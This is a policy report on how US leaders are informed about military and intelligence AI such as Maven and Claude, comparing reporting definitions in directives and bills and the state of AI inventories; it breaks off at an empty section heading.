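# How Congress and the President Are Told About High-Risk Military and Intelligence AI

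## How AI enters military and intelligence decisions, and why leaders may not know

National security AI is artificial intelligence that military or intelligence agencies use in their missions rather than in office work. Armed forces use it to find targets, plan operations and steer weapons. Intelligence agencies use it to translate intercepted calls, search satellite images and draft reports. Both use it to attack and defend computer networks. In the United States, the main users are the Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the administration also calls the Department of War), the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the National Security Agency (NSA), a Pentagon agency that intercepts foreign communications. Most of this work is secret, but the president and Congress still answer to voters for it. They can do so only if someone tells them which tools the agencies use, what risks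 those tools carry and when they fail.

Several kinds of AI can enter these decisions. A decision-support system is software that recommends or ranks options, such as targets, while a person formally decides. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, stresses that the Pentagon's definition in Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, depends on what the software does and not on the machine's shape. So a cheap drone may count as autonomous while an expensive one may not. General-purpose language models, such as Anthropic's Claude, are trained on huge amounts of text and code. They fit neither definition neatly, because the same model could summarise an intercept for one user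 and suggest a plan of attack to another.

### From sensor to strike

A planned strike begins when a commander asks for options. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes the five steps that follow, in a sequence taken from the journalist Shashank Joshi. Intelligence staff build a database of possible targets, along with "no strike" lists of places such as schools. A specialist called a weaponeer matches targets with available munitions. A lawyer advises the commander on the consequences of various strikes. Planners turn the database into a war plan, and the operations staff write the orders that send aircraft.

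For example, a drone might film a missile launcher parked beside a warehouse, along with thousands of other things. The Pentagon's main targeting software is the Maven Smart System, which US forces used in the 2026 war with Iran. In Maven, a computer-vision model detects the launcher in the live video and a yellow box appears around it on an analyst's screen, as CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes. The analyst is responsible for checking the detection. Once someone has selected the launcher as a target, another algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could hit it, and the user can compare time to strike, distance and fuel. The user then picks one, orders the strike and watches the result in the same program.

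A person formally decides at each point, and Pentagon policy requires people to select all targets. But by then the software has already determined which objects anyone looked at closely and which weapon ranked first. It also allows far fewer people to do the work. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an Army corps using Maven matched the performance of the best-known targeting cell of the Iraq war with roughly 20 people, compared with more than 2,000 in the older cell, according to an assessment that CSIS quotes. This makes oversight harder, because far fewer people saw how a target was chosen or could explain it to an investigator afterwards.

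A decision-support system can come close to being an autonomous weapon. Rozouvan's *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, written after conversations with Palantir, the company that builds Maven, reports that parts of Palantir's software can run automatically to the point that a person approves the target and the system connects the sensor to the weapon. In trials, a soldier gave the approval on a phone or tablet. This is still decision support by the definitions above, but how much the soldier really decides depends on what the screen shows and for how long.

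Public accounts disagree about what language models add to Maven. Defense One says Claude is a sophisticated interface to Maven's other parts and does not directly recommend targets. CSIS cites Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the government's imagery agency, who said such models help analysts interpret an enemy's intent, develop courses of action and find patterns across thousands of detections. If Batir is right, the models help shape the options themselves, and calling them an interface understates their role.

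### From intercept to the president's desk

More people handle an intelligence report before it reaches a leader. In *ai and expertise*, Martin, a counterintelligence analyst writing under a pen name, describes intelligence as leaders delegating their senses and their sense-making. A policymaker cannot sit in on a foreign government's deliberations, so intelligence officers recruit sources, take photographs and intercept calls, then work out what they mean. AI now does part of both the sensing and the sense-making.

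The NSA's language software identifies speakers and translates from more than 90 languages, so that analysts can concentrate on a small fraction of millions of intercepts, according to an opinion article in The Cipher Brief. In September 2026, the agency's cybersecurity chief, David Imbordino, said it was looking at how AI could let it "triage so much more", as Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (2026) reported. The worst triage errors are those that analysts don't see. Analysts can reject a yellow box drawn around a school bus, but if the software ranks a call between two foreign generals as unimportant and they never hear it, they can't correct the mistake.

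If the call survives, an analyst combines it with other material, using AI to summarise and draft. The CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said in April 2026 that AI "coworkers" would help to draft key judgments and compare drafts with the agency's standards, but would not do the analysts' thinking. He said the agency had more than 300 AI projects in 2025 and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time (Defense One, *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*, 2026). Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) reports that no person took part in writing it. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial images, was already circulating products made entirely by machine in June 2025.

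The last step is the President's Daily Brief, a daily summary for the president and his closest advisers. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) coordinates contributions from all the intelligence agencies, and the director selects what goes in. Another article in The Cipher Brief observes that finished reports mostly leave out the alternatives an analyst considered and the biases of the sources. They may also leave out any sign that the software was used.

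The NGA has tried to prevent that for its own products. It labels them "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence) and marks whether a machine analysed the image, distributed the result or both. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, its director at the time, said that commanders, the secretary of defense and the president needed to know this to weigh the risk and ask questions. He also suggested, in Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*, that none of the other 17 intelligence agencies yet did the same routinely. A paper written by a person from machine-sorted intercepts could therefore have reached the same readers with no such label.

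### Who oversees, and who may be told

The president commands the armed forces and directs the intelligence agencies. He deals with them largely through the National Security Council, a body of senior officials that he chairs. The council's White House staff collect the agencies' views and prepare decisions. Congress divides its work on defence and intelligence among committees. The House and Senate armed services committees write the yearly defence policy law and oversee the Pentagon. The two intelligence committees oversee the CIA and the other intelligence agencies, and the appropriations committees decide how much money each programme gets.

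This division suits AI poorly. The NSA and the NGA belong to both the Pentagon and the intelligence community. According to CSIS, the NGA was partly responsible for Maven until March 2026, when the deputy secretary of defense ordered the Pentagon's own AI office to take it over entirely. The same software can be an intelligence programme one year and a military one the next, and there may be no single committee that has followed it throughout.

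Secrecy can also keep leaders from knowing. To see classified information, a person needs eligibility at the right level and a "need to know", meaning that their job requires that particular information. Members of Congress get eligibility with their office, but their staff must hold clearances. Access is tighter still for compartments that protect intelligence sources and methods, and for the Pentagon's special access programs, which admit only people whom officials have approved by name. For the most sensitive of these programs, the secretary of defense can waive the usual reports and inform only the chair and the senior minority member of each defense committee. Those legislators may have nobody to ask whether the briefing made sense.

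Need-to-know rules also keep information from officials within the executive branch. Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, gives the example of a Justice Department lawyer who is cleared for the nuclear secrets in one case but not for any information about a counter-terrorism operation elsewhere. Her interviewer, who once worked on national security law in the government, recalled that very little was visible even from close up (Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja 2025, *The Double Black Box*). A White House aide can be uninformed for the same reason.

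Congress depends on the executive for most of what it learns, a weakness Deeks stressed in a lecture that Handrinos (2026) reports in *Accountability Within the Double Black Box*. *Losing public law values*, an extract from Deeks's book published by the Miller Center, notes that even committees with access to highly classified programmes have had persistent trouble understanding the technically complex ones.

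### The double black box

Deeks calls the combined problem the "double black box". The outer box is official secrecy, which hides an agency's use of a tool. The inner box is the tool itself, because even the people who built a machine-learning system generally cannot trace how it got from its input to its recommendation. In Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, she concludes that outsiders will find it harder to check the executive, and that the officials making the decisions will not fully understand how they are made.

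The opacity of an algorithm matters most to people who already have access to the secret programs that use it. A government lawyer can ask a policymaker what he took into account, but may be unable to find out what data a contractor used to train an algorithm, whether that data was collected unlawfully, or which factors affect the algorithm's output. Engineers then gain influence because they settle these matters while building the system, often without training in law or policy.

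An experiment that Deeks describes to Rozenshtein and colleagues illustrates how much programmers decide when they turn law into software. Lisa Shay and her co-workers divided 52 programmers into three groups and had them write software to enforce a speed limit, using real driving data. One group was to apply the letter of the law, another its intent, and the third a detailed specification. The groups' programs issued very different numbers of tickets to the same drivers, because the programmers had to decide questions such as whether three seconds of speeding counted and whether two offences within a few miles were one. If a speed limit leaves that much to the programmer, a president who hears that a targeting tool "complies with the law of war" learns little about how its programmers interpreted that law.

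Rozenshtein objects that people are black boxes too, since they give false reasons for what they did and often believe them. Deeks grants this, but replies that Congress can call a cabinet secretary to testify and keep asking questions until it gets something close to the truth. This works for the decision to adopt a tool, but less well for a single strike or warning, where the secretary's honest answer may be only that "the system ranked it first". Asking the system to explain its answer does not help much, because a model can produce a plausible explanation unrelated to how it reached that answer.

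Intelligence agencies' own rules require a finished report to show its sources, so that readers can check them, and to separate what analysts know from what they infer. Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* argues that language models make these rules much harder to follow, because nobody can reliably trace a model's statement to the material behind it, and the model may answer the same question differently next time. Software that makes a model retrieve and cite particular documents might help, but the government has not disclosed whether it uses any.

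The inner box is only a partial excuse, though, because testers can measure how often a system is wrong without understanding why. Doctors similarly used aspirin for decades before anyone could explain how it worked.

### Existence, use and performance

A leader may not know that an AI tool exists, that an agency uses it for a given purpose, or how well it performs. Secrecy can hide all three, and a leader who learns one may still not know the others.

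Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Anthropic's AI model Claude to classified networks, but what agencies did with it there was much less clear. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service (2026), which does research for Congress, noted that the Pentagon had not publicly outlined the full range of uses. The Service relied on Anthropic's statements and press reports. Some of those reports said that Claude was used in the January 2026 operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and that Anthropic had gone to the Pentagon with questions. The committees may have known more from closed briefings. Still, if even the supplier had to ask, legislators should not assume that knowing about a contract means knowing about the missions.

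The same gap exists for intelligence. Patel (2025) writes in *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*, a review of Deeks's book, that legislators may not know whether officials used AI to produce a key report or what part an autonomous system played in harm to civilians. They may therefore not know which incidents to investigate.

Performance is the hardest thing to learn about, even for a well-known system. The Pentagon's AI chief, Stanley (2026), told the House Armed Services Committee that Maven and a companion data platform had enabled US forces to strike more than 13,000 targets in Iran within weeks. That figure measures output and doesn't show how many of the targets were correctly identified in the database. Outside experts disagree about whether faster targeting has meant weaker checks. CSIS holds that Maven can speed up targeting without any loss of rigour,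 while Defense One concludes from a strike on a school that targeting was moving faster than people could check it. Neither one mistaken strike nor a description of the software's capabilities can establish an error rate.

For some intelligence uses, it may be impossible to measure an AI model's error rate. Testers can check on a range whether software recognises a missile launcher. But Just Security points out that if a model flags a man as a future attacker and he never attacks, no one can say whether the model was wrong or something stopped him.

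### Being told and being able to stop it

Here, visibility means that a leader knows about a tool, its use or its performance, and control means the power to change or stop it. A senator who learns in a classified briefing that an agency relies on a faulty system cannot order the agency to switch it off and cannot freely tell the public. Congress has other powers, which Deeks lists for Rozenshtein and colleagues: it can pass laws, withhold money, hold hearings and delay the president's nominees. Most of these need a majority, and a majority may not want to act, given what Patel describes as broad agreement in Washington that AI is the key to winning a new cold war with China.

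But those powers are of little use against a system nobody in Congress has heard of. Deeks imagines officials admitting at a hearing that a system had found a hidden missile site but had also, a couple of times, led them to bomb a village. Congress could then cut off the money until the system reached a set level of accuracy. It could have done so before the hearing, but it had no reason to until it learned of the errors. Even before Congress votes, officials who expect the committee to ask why a system chose one target over another have an incentive to buy systems that can give some explanation.

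The president is in a stronger position because he can give an order, though agencies may need time to carry it out. After a dispute over Anthropic's limits on the use of Claude, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the model within six months. The Pentagon had relied on Anthropic alone for its classified work, and a senior official, Emil Michael, admitted that he could not just turn on other models, according to CSIS.

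Cyber operations leave people the least time to react. Deeks worries that American and foreign cyber tools, responding to each other faster than people can follow, could escalate into armed conflict without anyone having decided to start one. Even a full and honest account of such an exchange might reach Congress too late for it to have a say in whether the country goes to war.

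## Which AI uses are serious enough to report upward

A duty to report must specify which events or systems trigger it. The trigger is fairly clear for troops, because the War Powers Resolution requires the president to notify Congress within 48 hours of sending US forces into hostilities that Congress has not authorised. The trigger is harder to define for AI, because one office may use a model to schedule meetings while another uses it to plan air strikes. A reporting rule could use any of at least six existing or proposed definitions, though most were written with testing or approval in mind.

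### Six definitions

Deeks (2023), in *Regulating National Security AI Like Covert Action?*, starts from the law on covert action, which makes the president approve such operations and share the approvals with a few members of Congress. Her statute would cover any AI tool that poses a significant risk of loss of life. It would also cover a tool if leaking its existence or use could foreseeably do serious damage to US diplomatic or military relations. She has four kinds of tool in mind:

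- tools that could autonomously start an armed conflict or the use of nuclear weapons;
- tools that autonomously start the use of physical force;
- tools that lead directly to decisions to detain or prosecute people;
- tools that might cause dangerous international tension if an adversary discovered them.

The test and the list don't quite match, so Congress would need to put both in the law. A tool that leads to detentions is on the list, but it fails the test if it kills nobody and offends no foreign government. The part of the test about leaks also has an odd effect on intelligence work, because it covers software that spies on an ally flawlessly but leaves out software that mistranslates routine intercepts, even if the mistranslations do more to mislead the president.

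Directive 3000.09 is narrower, because it covers only weapons and excludes cyber tools. The Pentagon revised it in January 2023, in the first major update since 2012 (Scharre, 2023, *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*). Under the directive, an autonomous weapon can "select and engage" targets by itself. An operator-supervised weapon also selects its own targets, but a person watches and can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only single targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. These categories help determine which weapons need senior review, which is approval by top Pentagon officials.

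NSM-25, President Biden's October 2024 memorandum on national security AI, came with a much wider list and also applied to the intelligence agencies. The accompanying White House framework called a use "high-impact" if the AI's output was a principal basis for a decision that could create significant risks to, among other things, national security, human rights, privacy or safety. Its examples included classifying someone as a terrorist or other security threat in a way that could affect their liberty, and using AI as the sole means of producing finished intelligence. The framework also banned agencies from tracking people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, removing people from steps critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons, or circulating analysis that came only from AI without warning the reader. President Trump's memorandum NSPM-11 replaced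 NSM-25 on 5 June 2026.

The House's wording comes from its draft of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly defence policy law. In a subcommittee text of May 2026, section 1513 of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would require the Pentagon to write policies for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and for AI that it intends to use to "support, recommend, or materially influence" operational decisions about using force, including planning, target development and weaponeering. The House passed its bill in July, and on 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a text that the two chambers had negotiated.

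The phrase people usually quote, "materially influence", does little to limit the rule because the three verbs are alternatives. A system that only "supports" a decision qualifies, however slight its influence. The word "intended" may limit the rule more. If a planner pastes intelligence reports into a chatbot that the Pentagon bought for office work, the Pentagon could argue that it never intended the chatbot for decisions about force.

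Two Senate bills offer further definitions. One is S.4656, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, introduced on 2 June. It would require the secretary of defense to designate categories of "high-consequence" AI, including five set by the bill: nuclear targeting and launch, support to lethal targeting, cyber operations likely to have effects outside the Pentagon's own systems, autonomous weapons, and certain analysis of people inside the United States. The secretary could add others that present a material risk of death, unlawful force, "strategic surprise" or major mission failure. The bill's definitions also mention mission-critical logistics and decision support in time-sensitive operations, but neither is among the five required categories, so a secretary could apparently leave them out.

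Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced S.4697, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, six days later. The bill defines an autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, or engage" targets without further human involvement. The "or" means that a homing missile could count, because it engages a target by itself after a person has chosen it. The bill's design rules are narrower and apply to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that use AI to generate, rank, recommend or engage targets or courses of action. A separate list of banned uses, several of which resemble NSM-25's prohibitions, would apply to any AI the Pentagon uses.

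### Five hard cases

The table applies each definition to five cases. Several answers are judgements, because nobody has yet had to apply the bills to a real system.

| Definition | Tool ranks targets and a person approves | Language model summarises intelligence for a strike planner | Tool nominates people for surveillance or detention | Autonomous cyber defence hits back | Model update changes behaviour but not purpose |
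|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deeks | Yes by her test, no by her list | Arguable | Detention yes; surveillance only if a leak would do serious damage | Probably | Only after a significant failure |
| Directive 3000.09 | No | No | No | No | Only in a weapon it covers |
| NSM-25 framework | Yes, if a principal basis for the decision | Rarely | Yes, if it classifies people as threats | For some kinds of software | No separate trigger |
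| House draft | Yes | Yes, if the Pentagon intended that use | Only for decisions about force | Unclear | Yes, if the change is "material" |
| S.4656 (Gillibrand) | Yes | Yes | Certain people inside the US; others mainly for lethal targeting | Yes | Only if the new behaviour is "materially concerning" |
| S.4697 (Schiff) | Only as part of a weapon system | Only as part of a weapon system | Bans some uses, no general trigger | Unclear | Yes, in a covered weapon, if the algorithm differs materially |

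Maven, the target-ranking tool from the previous section, contributes to decisions that kill people, so it meets Deeks's test. But a person approves each target, so Maven doesn't start the use of force "autonomously" and isn't on her list. A president's lawyers could choose whichever reading they preferred. If Congress wants to hear about tools like Maven, it should drop the word "autonomously" or name target recommendation separately, as both the House draft and Gillibrand's bill do.

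The summarising model is harder to classify because it recommends nothing. Suppose an old report describes a building as a barracks and a newer one says that a clinic has moved in. The model's summary mentions only the barracks, and the planner adds the building to the list. Under NSM-25's framework, officials could say that the summary was one input among many, not a principal basis for the strike. Gillibrand's bill handles this better because its targeting category includes "intelligence fusion", the merging of reports from different sources. But the category could also cover almost any software that an intelligence officer uses near a targeting cell.

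The largest gap concerns the tool that nominates people. Deeks's list covers detention but not surveillance, and even for detention the tool must lead "directly" to the decision. An agency could argue that it doesn't if an analyst reviews the names. The House draft covers only the use of force. Gillibrand's domestic category covers US persons (mainly citizens and permanent residents) inside the country, but the NSA's main job is to collect intelligence on foreigners abroad. A tool that picked 500 foreigners for phone surveillance would fall outside her fixed categories unless it also supported lethal targeting. NSM-25's framework covered classifying people as threats most directly, but it is no longer in force.

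In the cyber case, suppose software detects an intrusion, traces it to a server in another country and disables the server within seconds. The server turns out to belong to a hospital whose computers the attackers had hijacked. Gillibrand's bill has the most useful wording, because it applies when the effects reach systems that the Pentagon doesn't own or control. It would cover this software, but not software that only blocks traffic at the Pentagon's own network. Deeks's test probably covers this case too, because a leak could damage relations with the other country. Under the House draft, coverage depends on whether disabling a server is an "employment of force", which the draft doesn't define.

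An update to an existing tool looks like the least dramatic case but would arise most often. For example, a supplier might improve the vision model in a targeting tool so that it marks 30% more vehicles as military, while the tool's purpose and users stay the same. Under Deeks's proposal, Congress would hear about significant failures and significant changes in a tool's use, but not about a change in its behaviour unless something went wrong. Schiff's bill would require a new review if a weapon's algorithms differ materially from those that officials approved. The House draft also mentions material changes to software, models and data, but it calls for procedures to field the changed system rapidly.

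### The dispute over the Pentagon's definitions

NSPM-11 ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and to review it every year after. Noah Tan argues in Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) that the existing categories are sound but their boundaries are too loosely defined. In his best example, reconnaissance finds a formation of enemy tanks, and 20 minutes later a commander sends a swarm of drones to destroy it. The swarm is semi-autonomous because a particular formation counts as a specific target group. But by the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover.

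If a tank formation scatters after a commander has chosen it as a target, it is unclear whether the drones may hunt for single tanks that seem to belong to it. If they may, the software decides which tanks those are, and the commander has rather little say in what is attacked. It is also unclear whether the commander is responsible if the swarm then breaks the law of war. Tan wants the Pentagon to state how narrowly it defines a target group. Schiff's bill settles part of this by ruling out general classes, such as every tank of one model, but it doesn't settle the case of a scattered formation, which isn't a general class.

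Tan also points out that a weapon's abilities and its actual use can differ. Anduril, a defence company, has marketed its Altius drone as able to carry out a whole mission while an operator supervises. In a 2023 interview, the company's chief executive said that an operator still makes the final decision to engage. So soldiers reportedly use what could be an autonomous weapon as a semi-autonomous one. If a reporting rule classifies weapons by how they are currently used, a commander could change the drone's category by changing an order, and Congress might not hear of it. Gillibrand's bill avoids this problem in its limits on autonomous weapons by exempting a semi-autonomous weapon only if it has no mode meant to work autonomously.

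Tan's other request concerns AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Scale AI, a company that sells such systems, describes "agentic warfare", in which agents would plan and test operations and propose courses of action to commanders. It isn't clear where this fits in the directive's categories. Tan adds that AI has already done or advised on work that comes before and after anyone aims a weapon in the war in Iran.

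People inside the Pentagon have misread the directive too. A former official whose office rewrote it recalls in War on the Rocks that many Pentagon staff believed it prohibited autonomous weapons, while advocacy groups seemed to think the Pentagon was stockpiling killer robots. If staff could misread the directive for a decade, legislators who see a short briefing could too.

Even the word "select" is open to dispute. Heather Roff, a researcher at Arizona State University, asked in the Future of Life Institute's *Problem Defining Autonomous Weapons* whether it means "detect". If so, a weapon's software has selected a vehicle once it draws a box around the vehicle, whereas a person may still be doing the selecting if the word means choosing what to attack.

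Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of CSIS think the definition needs a larger change than Tan does. They would count any "agent" that can select and engage targets without further human intervention as an autonomous weapon, whether it sits inside one munition or is software that commands many. They argue that the decision to strike is moving from the drone to the software that directs it. Their definition makes sense for a future system that assigns drones to targets by itself, but it wouldn't cover Maven as the Pentagon describes it, because a person still approves each target. Congress could therefore adopt the definition and still not be told about the target-ranking tool in the table.

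Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who both worked on these questions at the Pentagon, would keep decision-support systems separate from weapons. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* (2026), they divide a military operation into the decision to start it, the targeting process, and the use of particular weapons. They place decision-support systems in the targeting process and write that these "are not weapon systems". They also reject the yes-or-no question behind the directive's categories, because they see autonomy as a matter of degree that depends on both the technology and how people choose to use it. If they are right, defining "specific target groups" more clearly will shift some disputes but not end them.

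Another objection to precision is that the right limits for target groups may vary with the setting. The directive requires that weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment", and Tan himself reports that US diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that this phrase was deliberately vague for the same reason. A fixed limit on time or distance might be too strict for three warships on an empty sea, which stay recognisable for hours, and too loose for three trucks in a city, which can disappear into traffic within a minute.

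According to *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), the definition's phrase "select and engage" covers mundane systems that have existed for decades. Horowitz and Kahn mention the Patriot missile system and the guns that defend Navy ships, both from the 1980s, which can detect and fire at incoming threats faster than any person. A report to Congress that listed every autonomous weapon would include many familiar machines and omit the newer software that chooses what to bomb.

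Horowitz and Kahn's separation of weapons from decision-support seems the better starting point for reporting. Tan's clarifications would still help with weapons, but decision-support needs its own reporting trigger. The House draft partly does this by naming the two groups separately, although it would govern both through a revised weapons directive and other policies. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington research group, called the draft a "big change" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* (2026), because the Pentagon would have to govern the software it used to plan strikes in Iran.

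### Tool, use or single decision

Even with a clear definition, an agency must know whether each report should describe a tool, a use of that tool, or a single decision someone made with its help.

Deeks's proposal would mostly have the president approve AI tool by tool, signing a short document that describes the tool and names the agencies that may use it. This suits a purpose-built weapon better than a general-purpose language model, because "the Pentagon uses Claude" could mean anything from drafting emails to planning raids. Some weapons have the same problem. The Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* observes that many existing weapons, such as a system that shoots down incoming rockets and shells, fit several of the Pentagon's definitions depending on the mode they are in.

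Reporting every decision would give Congress the most detail, but it could produce more notices than committee staff can read. Suppose a system proposes 1,000 targets a day and a committee receives a notice for each one. If a staff member spent two minutes on each notice, reading a single day's notices would take more than 33 hours. Four people working eight hours a day, seven days a week, would still fall behind.

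If a system proposes about 1,000 targets a day and one officer is on duty at a time, that officer has 86 seconds for each proposal, without breaks. Spending ten minutes on each would take about 167 hours of work a day, or 21 people on eight-hour shifts. So a leader who hears that "a human approves every target" should ask how many people are approving them. A pace of 1,000 proposals a day is plausible, since US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in Iran within weeks, and a system may propose many targets that nobody strikes.

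The remaining option is to report on the use, meaning a particular tool doing a particular job in a particular setting, such as Maven ranking targets for the US command in the Middle East. A committee can read descriptions of a few dozen uses. The House draft comes close to this by calling for twice-yearly reports on the systems and "use cases" that the Pentagon has reviewed. But a system that made 1,000 proposals a day would make more than 180,000 between reports. If 1% were wrong, there would be over 1,800 errors, and a description of the use wouldn't reveal them. The report therefore also needs the error rate, the number of proposals that people rejected and the time they spent on each proposal.

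Gillibrand's bill requires notice before the "initial operational deployment of a category" of high-consequence AI. Under a literal reading, the Pentagon would have to tell Congress about the first system that recommends targets, but not about a second one from another company with twice the error rate. The bill also says that the notice must describe "the application", which suggests that its drafters had individual systems in mind. They could fix the wording by requiring notice for each new use within a category.

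Reporting every model update would multiply the reports again. The House draft also aims to make new AI models available on the Pentagon's shared platforms within 30 days of their public release. If an agency had one model in 50 high-risk uses and replaced it every two months, reporting each change in each use would produce 300 reports a year, most of them describing small improvements. A better rule would have the agency rerun the same tests after every update and report only when the results changed by more than a set amount. If a targeting tool suddenly marked 30% more vehicles, Congress would then hear about it before it caused a mistaken strike, provided that the tests resembled wartime conditions.

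### Missing too much or reporting too much

If the reporting trigger is too narrow, the harm is hard to see. Leaders who don't receive reports on decision-support systems assume there is little to know and have no obvious reason to widen the rule. If the trigger is too broad, committee staff can see that they are getting too many reports and ask Congress to change it. This is a reason to start with a broad trigger, but not a decisive one, because an agency can hide a worrying system in a long report almost as effectively as by leaving it out, and few staff have the clearances to read the reports.

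Broad rules also slow the work. Bill Bender, a retired general and former chief information officer of the Air Force, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that AI in target planning "begs for legislative oversight", but he expected it would be hard to loosen the restrictions quickly enough as the tools improved. Horowitz and Kahn complain that the Senate's draft defence bill contained dozens of pages of very detailed rules on autonomous weapons and AI. Their complaint is stronger against rules on how to build a weapon than against a duty to report its use, because reporting doesn't restrict the weapon.

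The usual compromise is to cover many systems and sort them, so that only the most serious are reported upward. Under the House draft, the Pentagon would sort them by mission, autonomy, human involvement and the consequences of the operation. Human involvement needs the most scrutiny. An agency could rank a targeting system as low-risk because a person approves each strike, even if that person has 86 seconds to decide and almost never refuses. The consequences of an error should count for more, since they are the same whether or not a person approved the strike.

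The choice of who decides which uses to report is as important as the criteria. The House draft lets the secretary of defense set the criteria, but the secretary's department would often prefer fewer reports. Gillibrand's five fixed categories give the secretary less discretion but could become outdated in a few years. A law could fix some categories and let both the committees and the secretary add others.

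Deeks suggests that the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies may need separate statutes, because they have different missions, legal powers and congressional committees. The House provision and both Senate bills apply only to the Department of Defense, which includes the NSA and the NGA. None of the three proposals would require the CIA to tell anyone if it used the same software to choose people for surveillance.

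## Inventories, logs and incident reports

An agency can report only what someone has recorded, whatever rule Congress adopts. An inventory lists the AI systems an agency uses, with their purposes and risk levels. A log is software's record of what a system did in a single case, such as recommending a strike on one building. An incident report is a person's account of something that went wrong or nearly did.

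An agency can keep one of these records well and the others badly. With a perfect Pentagon inventory, a committee can see that Maven exists and ranks targets, but it needs a log to find out why Maven ranked a particular warehouse first. Logs are also of little use alone, because a system that makes 1,000 recommendations a day produces 365,000 logs a year. Nobody will know which one to open without an incident report, such as one stating that the warehouse held flour.

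### What happened to the inventory duty

NSM-25 required the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other agencies with national security systems to keep a yearly inventory of their high-impact AI. Each agency had to share updates with its head and the president's national security adviser, but did not have to share them with Congress or the public. The inventory also depended on each agency's own view of what was high-impact.

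That duty ended on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) "rescinds and replaces" NSM-25 "and associated guidance", which includes the framework that came with it. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, objects that the new memorandum has no comparable framework. Agencies may well have kept their lists for their own use, but NSPM-11 doesn't require them to.

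NSPM-11 ordered a replacement policy. The Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body, and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office, had 90 days to issue rules for AI in national security systems, "including implementation and reporting requirements". Trump re-established the committee the same month (Edwards, *Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy*, 2026). The deadline was 3 September, but in early December there was still no public sign of the policy. The government may have issued it without publishing it, and NSPM-11 also called for a classified annex. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether an intelligence agency must now keep any inventory of its AI.

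Under NSPM-11, the new policy should match the civilian rules, such as OMB's memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025, "to the extent appropriate". Those rules require civilian agencies to list their AI uses every year and publish a version of the list. But M-25-21 doesn't apply to AI that forms part of a national security system, a legal category that includes classified systems and those used for intelligence, weapons or the command of forces. The inventory rules also exempt the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies entirely, so even a Pentagon chatbot that answers questions about pay needn't be listed.

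For a July 2025 study of generative AI, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, selected 12 agencies but could review the inventories of only 11, because this exemption meant the Pentagon didn't have to submit one. Officials who use the civilian rules as a model could copy either the inventory requirement or the exemption.

Even agencies that must keep an inventory don't always do it well. GAO found incomplete entries in the civilian inventories for fiscal 2022. The total number of uses listed was also much higher than the number of working systems, because most uses were still being planned and agencies reported only about 200 in operation.

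### How complete the Pentagon's own list is

The Pentagon has inventoried its AI despite its exemption. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (March 2022) examined the department's first inventory and found that it left out classified activities, which include much of the targeting and intelligence work. Officials said later phases would fix this. GAO recommended a roadmap towards a complete list, and it now marks that recommendation as "implemented" because the Pentagon gave OMB a roadmap after an executive order of October 2023. The Pentagon had only planned how to complete the inventory, but a leader who saw "implemented" might think it was already complete.

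Four years later, the Pentagon still had no firm total. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026), it had reported 378 AI use cases by February, meaning specific scenarios in which someone uses AI. The officials who supplied the number were still looking for more information and thought the real total was probably higher, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

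They were probably right. In December the Defense Health Agency, which runs military hospitals, reported more than 400 AI projects of its own (Dille, *Defense Health Agency reports widespread AI adoption*, 2026). That figure and the department's 378 "use cases" are ten months apart, and a "project" may be smaller than a "use case". Still, it would be odd if one health agency had more AI than its whole department, so either the two offices count very differently or the department's list has large gaps. Either way, a legislator learns very little from the figure of 378 and can't tell from it how many of those uses help to choose targets.

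General-purpose tools make counting harder still. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for commercial chatbots, had more than 2 million users in one week (Graham 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). An inventory could list it on a single line as an office assistant. But if one user in 1,000 asked it about a target or an intelligence report, more than 2,000 people would be using it for missions that week. The people who buy the software can't know this, so an inventory of uses has to draw on what users do.

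A useful inventory entry would cover a single use of a tool. It would list the users, the responsible officer, whether the tool is in use or only planned, the current version, and the date and error rate of the last test. The intelligence agencies need such entries as much as the Pentagon does, because a committee can't decide which of the CIA's more than 300 projects to ask about from the total alone.

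### What a log needs to contain

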